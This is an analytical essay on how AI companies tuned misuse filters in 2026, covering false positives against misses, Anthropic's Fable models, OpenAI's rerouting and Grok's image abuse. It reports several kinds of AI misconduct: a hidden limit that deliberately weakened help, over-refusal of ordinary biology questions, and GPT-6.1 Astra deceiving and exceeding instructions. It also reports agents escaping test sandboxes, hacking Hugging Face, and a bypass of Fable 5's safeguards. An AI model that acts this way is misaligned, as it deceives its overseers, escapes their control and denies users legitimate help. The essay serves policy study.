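Fallback rates vary widely between users, which the average doesn't show. If 4% of sessions concern biology and nearly all of them trigger a fallback, the overall rate is still about 4%, but biologists can hardly use the model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

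Anthropic also had some evidence on whether its safeguards missed harmful uses. Outsiders it paid to attack the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful uses. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a short test.

The angriest complaints concerned a safeguard that users couldn't see. Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic and argued that the restriction avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break the company's terms.

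Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the hidden limit "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

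Hiding a filter may make it harder for determined users to find its limits, but it also makes false positives much harder to count. Programmers who see a fallback notice can report a mistake, but if the filter weakens an answer without notice, they may just conclude that the model is bad at the task.

### Withdrawal and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order even covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

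Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that every other model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

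Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic told users that the new classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

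Anthropic announced both this tightening and its cost. It also had a far more immediate incentive than Block, which was fined years after its backlog began. If Fable 5 earned $10 million a day (an invented figure), its 19 days off the market cost Anthropic $190 million.

But a penalty this large can also encourage a company to block harmless requests. If Anthropic was right that the reported technique gave attackers nothing new, the stricter classifier inconvenienced programmers for little benefit. The government's decision to lift the controls suggests the changes satisfied it, but doesn't show how dangerous the original behaviour was.

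Some users thought the returning model had become less intelligent. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group found the model itself unchanged, but the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8.

### What the August change did to biology

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, which became a running joke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one user as saying that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

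According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for feedback, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could then get help with lab results, symptoms and ordinary biology lessons. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, which by then was to the newer Opus 5.

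In Anthropic's diagram of the change, requests run from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right, and the classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary. At launch, the boundary was far to the left, so the classifier also blocked a wide "safety margin" of probably harmless requests. In August, Anthropic moved the boundary to the right.

Moving a filter's boundary so that it blocks less is like raising its blocking threshold, which usually lets more harm through. In June, Anthropic explained that a wider margin for its cyber filter meant missing fewer harmful requests. But it also said that the August classifier was better at telling harmless biology from dangerous biology. That improvement could make up for a narrower margin, but confirming this would require measuring how many harmful requests the classifier misses.

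Suppose the June classifier catches 1,000 biology requests, 10 of them from people trying to make a weapon, and the August classifier catches only 150 of the same requests. The change was a refinement if those 150 include all 10 dangerous requests, but if they include only 8, the new classifier misses a fifth of the dangerous requests. Fallbacks fall by 85% in either case. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but didn't publish a rate.

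### Both kinds of error at Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presented it partly as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Anthropic reported that the new cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. It also repeated its figure of an 85% reduction for biology, but according to the system card, Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so this seems to be the August reduction rather than a new one.

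The filters still lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, which is the same model, scored 60.9%. A footnote attributed the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The filters therefore reduced the score by about 8%, or three to four tasks, even though paddo points out that none of the benchmark's subjects is cybersecurity.

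Each score has a standard error of about two points, so some of the 5.1-point gap could be due to chance. The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the benchmark before it finished improving the filters, so customers may have lost less performance than the gap indicates. A better fallback model can reduce that loss without any change to the filter. Opus 5, which now answers biology requests that Fable blocks, scored 52.3%.

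But a fallback can also weaken protection. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse on alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models it fell back to answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

The system card provides better evidence on misses than the August announcement does. It covers both the harmful requests that the model itself failed to refuse and the harmless ones it wrongly refused, measured with the classifiers switched off.

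| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it helped with, no added instructions | 3.06% | 5.33% |
| Harmless requests it refused, no added instructions | 0.01% | 0% |
| Harmful requests it helped with, on Claude.ai | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Harmless requests it refused, on Claude.ai | 0.59% | 0.34% |

On Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, wrongful refusals fell by 42% and misses barely changed, as should happen with a refinement. For developers who use the model without those instructions, misses rose by 74%, while wrongful refusals were already so low that they could hardly fall.

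Anthropic disclosed this decline when it released the model. It said that its grading is deliberately strict and that production safeguards add protection. It attributed most of the shortfall relative to Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the request but then gave practical details meant to reduce harm. Because Anthropic knew and published the figures, this looks more like an open decision to accept a weaker result than like erosion.

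The card reports that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers got the maximum score on a test of how many harmful examples they flag, and that Fable 5.1 was about as hard for an automated attacker to defeat as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though it obtained four with the help of a weaker model. Gray Swan, also an outside tester, used an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

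These staged attacks can measure harms too rare for an A/B test, and they make refinement fairly plausible, but they can't rule out a small increase in misses. Zero misses in 100 attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. And if two strong classifiers both catch every harmful example in a test, the test can't show whether one is slightly better.

Anthropic also changed what counts as a miss. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, because people who have the source code are more often defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. A thief with stolen source code can now get help that Fable 5 was meant to refuse, but this doesn't lower the classifier's score, because the policy allows it. The change may well be right, since far more programmers than thieves have source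 code to check. But Anthropic made this policy change openly, and we shouldn't count it as an improvement in the classifier's accuracy.

### Fable 5.2 and the evidence still needed

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests, which Anthropic says involved no loss of protection. Anthropic still tells users on its help page to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity work, and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research.

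| Change in 2026 | Evidence on false positives | Evidence on misses | Most likely description |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: new cyber classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged | Reported technique blocked over 99% of the time | Open tightening |
| August: biology classifier | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | "Still generally" triggers on harmful requests | Possible refinement |
| September: Fable 5.1's cyber filters | False positives down 60% | Top score on Anthropic's test, and outside attacks | Probable refinement, plus an open policy change |
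| November: Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer requests blocked in early tests | As strong as before, according to Anthropic | Refinement if Anthropic is right |

Anthropic clearly faced commercial pressure to loosen the filters. Axios described the September changes as addressing a major criticism from developers, at a time when many people expected Anthropic to file for a share sale. But Anthropic had said at the launch that it would reduce false positives, and the original filters were so strict that a careful company with no competitors would probably have loosened them too. We can't infer from the commercial pressure whether the changes let more harm through.

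An outsider would learn most from the results of running a fixed set of harmful requests through every version since June. Comparing each version only with the previous one could let small increases in missed requests add up unnoticed, the same weakness NASA's launch approvals had. The definition of harm would also have to stay fixed, and any policy change would have to be reported separately.

Such a test could detect a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2% with about 2,400 harmful requests per version, according to the formula for A/B tests. An outside body should choose the requests and keep them secret so that nobody can train the classifier on them. That body would also need to keep hiring people to attack each version, because real attackers change their methods.

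Anthropic could also estimate how many harmful requests its filters miss in real use by reviewing requests that scored just below the threshold, as banks do in below-the-line testing. It already keeps traffic from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days to detect attacks and false positives. A random sample would be much less useful because, if one request in a million is harmful, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any harmful requests.

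### OpenAI's rerouting and identity checks

OpenAI adopted a similar system for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as for help stealing passwords, and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. If a request seemed to carry a high risk of misuse, OpenAI could reroute it to the older GPT-5.2.

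OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that earlier restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work". It notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning an attack. The programme let individuals regain access by verifying their identity, and companies could apply for a whole team. Security researchers who needed even fewer restrictions could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

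OpenAI's approach differed from Anthropic's mainly in who could get access. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, whereas an independent researcher could apply to OpenAI without belonging to a large organisation. Opening applications to individuals should help more defenders, but an identity document reveals less about someone's purpose than a detailed review of an organisation does. Meta's experience is a reason for caution, because advertisers it had verified still placed many bad ads. OpenAI's rules continued to forbid trusted users from stealing data, spreading malware or testing systems without permission.

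OpenAI warned that while it adjusted its safeguards, they might affect developers and security professionals. Its announcement includes no false positive or miss rate, so readers can't tell whether giving trusted users access also allowed more misuse.

### Biologists and security defenders

Biologists have a good case against broad filters, because dangerous knowledge is often part of ordinary medical research. Anthropic itself gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens and venom will also block people working on treatments.

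These false positives also harm people outside the company. If a lab gives up on Fable, Anthropic loses a customer, and patients may wait longer for a drug. A company that leaves the value of lost research out of the threshold formula can therefore set its filters too strictly, just as a platform that leaves out the victims of fraud can be too lenient. A fallback model can still do some of the work, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much research the filters have delayed.

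Defenders also complain that safeguards can block them during an attack, when they may need help. According to paddo, staff responding to a security incident in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that safeguards couldn't distinguish them from attackers. A hospital with intruders in its network has much less time to wait or try another model than an attacker whose request is blocked.

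Trusted access should help most with both problems, but it started slowly. In September, Anthropic's biology programme had only just enrolled its first participants and accepted only US organisations. Its cyber programme didn't yet include Mythos, and one commenter who claimed to be a member said Fable was still unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that organisations in both fields could apply for access to Mythos through expanded programmes.

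## AI release decisions under competition

Releasing a new model can change the answers hundreds of millions of people get on the same day, and a company that delays a release may lose users to a rival. The best-documented release decision of this kind is a ChatGPT update from April 2025 that made the chatbot flatter people. The case shows how OpenAI decided when an A/B test succeeded but some staff thought something was wrong. It can't show whether misuse filters weaken, because nobody was trying to get anything harmful out of the model.

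### The update that users liked

OpenAI trains its chatbot partly by rating its answers and adjusting the model towards those that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main rating, which had limited flattery.

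The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery that could have confirmed their concern. It released the update because of the users' response and later said this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four of them said that users in the test were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached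 the formal review, which would be a weakness in the review.

Users complained immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing HH three days after finishing the rollout. It went back to the version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

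The annoyance was obvious within a weekend, but more serious harm was much harder to see. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases have no comparison group, and some crises would have happened anyway among 800 million weekly users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test would need about 1.2 million users per group to detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.08%, and OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

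After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also added flattery tests to its launch process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. The next default model, GPT-5, flattered users less. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab helped compare the two models, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

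An A/B test like this one would be even worse at catching misuse, because a thief who gets good advice on breaking into a payment app will probably click thumbs-up and come back the next day.

### "Code Orange"

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

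This is good evidence that OpenAI saw a downside to its safer model and had a growth target that gave it a reason to reduce that downside, but it doesn't show that anyone weakened a safeguard to meet the target. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company tracks whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That measure is reasonable for most products, but it would also count people who had become dependent on the chatbot as successes.

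Around the same time, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted the project indefinitely in March 2026, saying it wanted to research the effects first.

### Grok's image tools

Users have misused the image tools of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok already had a "spicy" mode for sexual content before late December 2025, when X, the social network that xAI owns, made it easy to edit any posted picture by asking Grok. Users told Grok to edit pictures of women on X to show them in bikinis or see-through clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly.

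The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and didn't check the prompts, so the total includes an unknown number of pictures of people who had consented or didn't exist.

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. A spokesperson for Britain's prime minister objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Five days later, X said it had stopped the account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of their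 first 55 prompts.

Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" to Reuters' questions about its tests.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom (Britain's communications regulator), California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations in January. These authorities acted within weeks, while regulators fined Block years after Cash App's backlog began. The response to Grok was probably faster because anyone could see the images.

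The Washington Post reported that Musk had been promoting a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent with Grok, while xAI loosened its limits on sexual content. That resembles a growth target wearing down a safeguard, but xAI had advertised the permissive mode, so it loosened at least some of the limits openly. The change is also hard to justify with the threshold formula. Very few honest customers lose anything when Grok refuses to undress a stranger in a photograph, so a company that counted the harm to victims would block such requests even when the probability of harm was very low.

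### Clauses about less careful rivals

Two leading AI companies have written down what they might do if a competitor is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards that dangerous abilities require. When announcing it, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The adjustment also must not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stricter than the rival's.

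These conditions make the clause better than Countrywide's matching policy, because a public announcement would make the adjustment an open decision.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the company's broader promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It argues that if only the careful companies stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. According to Time, Anthropic still commits to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

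Each company can be right that its own lack of a filter adds little risk, even when the lack of filters across companies adds a lot. Suppose 100 criminals want help from an AI model, and two companies offer one. Half the criminals try one company first, and half try the other. Both companies' filters work perfectly, and 90% of the people one company blocks then try the other. If one company drops its filter, 95 criminals get help: the 50 who try that company first and 45 of the 50 blocked by the other. If the second company drops its filter too, the remaining five also get help. Each company can then correctly say that restoring its own filter would stop only five criminals, although restoring both would stop all 100.

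OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would slow this down, but the least careful company would still set the level of protection for everyone else. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models, had a different concern about Anthropic's revision. He told Time that moving away from fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, similar to Rasmussen's account of drift, in which danger rises slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

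Anthropic still has a serious argument for continuing, because total harm could increase if a careful company stopped and its customers moved to a less careful one. But Anthropic is making this judgment while earning money by continuing, and outsiders can't easily check how much safety research would be lost if it stopped.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against a simple race to the bottom. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, having planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports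 that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence helps to sell a model that works unattended, so OpenAI held back a model with a commercially valuable trait.

These were alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer and user intend. In misuse, the model may do exactly what a criminal asks. The people most exposed to GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would also have been OpenAI's customers. A business that gives an agent access to its files will soon drop one that exceeds its permissions and lies about it, much as Google's users stopped clicking on poor ads. Shelving the model is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a fault mainly hurt people who weren't its customers.

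OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting than it might have. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety.

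OpenAI had already slowed down after a more serious failure. Its own models had escaped from an internal test and carried out the attack in the July security incident at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the main model involved because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. TD Bank similarly left most of its transactions out of automated monitoring.

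OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the repairs caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks, the company paused one kind of training on the models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

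日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI's August policy was to pause within 30 minutes when staff couldn't rule out a false alarm on a critical breach. It is unclear whether this alert met that standard. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

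Meanwhile, Anthropic said its safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios notes that both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI accepted a delay that its closest rival did not, which the prisoner's dilemma wouldn't predict unless OpenAI expected carrying on to leave it worse off than delaying.

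### Who can stop a launch at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisers are in a similar position to Wells Fargo's chief risk officer, who could persuade and escalate but not give orders. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that have more force than advice because they could block even internal use.

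The framework also left some of the hardest rules unwritten. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework didn't specify how to respond to "Critical" abilities, the most dangerous level. By August 2026 OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, so it had to settle the requirements while building the model.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

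Several researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra but didn't want to rely on the company to repeat it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University calls for independent oversight, and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compares releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Carmakers that do this, though, face recalls and lawsuits.

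### Substitutes for chargebacks and licences

Lawsuits are the closest thing AI companies have to chargebacks. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It has since introduced alerts for parents and said that it made the safeguards more reliable. Some of this work may have started before the lawsuits, so we can't credit all of it to them.

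Someone harmed by AI misuse would have a harder case. Suppose a hacker uses an AI model to steal $1 million from a hospital. If the hospital has a 5% chance of learning which model was involved, and then a 20% chance of winning in court, the AI company's expected liability is $10,000, or 1% of the loss. By contrast, a shop usually bears the whole loss from a chargeback.

Business customers can punish an AI company faster than a court can, and they have good reason to leave if its agents misuse their data. But they will rarely notice when its misuse filters fail to stop an attack on someone else. They will notice when those filters block their own programmers, so their complaints mostly push the company to loosen them.

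The European Union has powers closer to those of a licensing body. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

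For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the largest fine would be $900 million. If releasing a model early would earn the company an extra $200 million, even that fine would deter it only if it expected more than a 22% chance of having to pay. Losing access to the European market could cost far more.

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but a June 2026 executive order called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). An analysis in Lawfare described these measures, together with the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market, as a licensing system in practice.

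But licences protect people best when companies know what they have to do to keep them. Visa publishes its limit of 1.5%, so a merchant can tell when it is at risk and reduce fraud. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. An AI company that doesn't know the requirements might focus on whatever officials last complained about, as Meta did when it cleaned up the searches that regulators used.

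OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared limits on how capable models may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's reasoning that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the standard solution is a rule that binds everyone. The proposal leaves the exact threshold open. One suggested measure is how well a model predicts text, which would indicate its capability but not how many harmful requests its filters miss.

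### Where the comparison fails

Payment companies learn from frequent small losses, but some AI harms could be extremely rare and very large. Suppose a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But a company worth $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation in late 2025, can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million a year. Even a perfect court system could make it pay for only a twentieth of the expected harm. A regulator that waited for losses to accumulate, as Visa does, would also have no losses to count until the catastrophe had happened.

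The victims of AI misuse may have no connection to the AI company. Ana can recover her money because her bank, the card network and the shop's bank have contracts with one another. A hospital that loses its records to AI-written malware has no such contract with the AI company. This problem is milder for scam ads because the people they cheat are the platform's users, who can report the ad or stop using the site.

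AI companies also rarely learn whether they made the right decision. A payment company can check its fraud scores against thousands of chargebacks, but when a model explains the password flaw in Ana's payment app, nobody tells the AI company whether the person who asked fixed the flaw or exploited it. Looking at more than one request helps, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human investigators to look for misuse across several accounts after release. But even over many requests, a careful attacker's questions can look like a careful engineer's, so a probability of misuse is much harder to calibrate than a fraud score.

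All of these safeguards depend on the company keeping control of the model. Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer then has no classifier to update, account to ban or trusted access to withdraw. OpenAI replaced its flattering chatbot in about a day, but the developer of an open model can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

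Open models also limit how long a filter on a closed model is useful. If an open model reaches the same hacking ability nine months later, the filter has mostly just delayed misuse by nine months. That delay may be very valuable if defenders use it to repair their software, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" for this reason. Once the open model is out, however, a company could invoke its clause on rivals and argue, with some truth, that its own filters no longer stop much.
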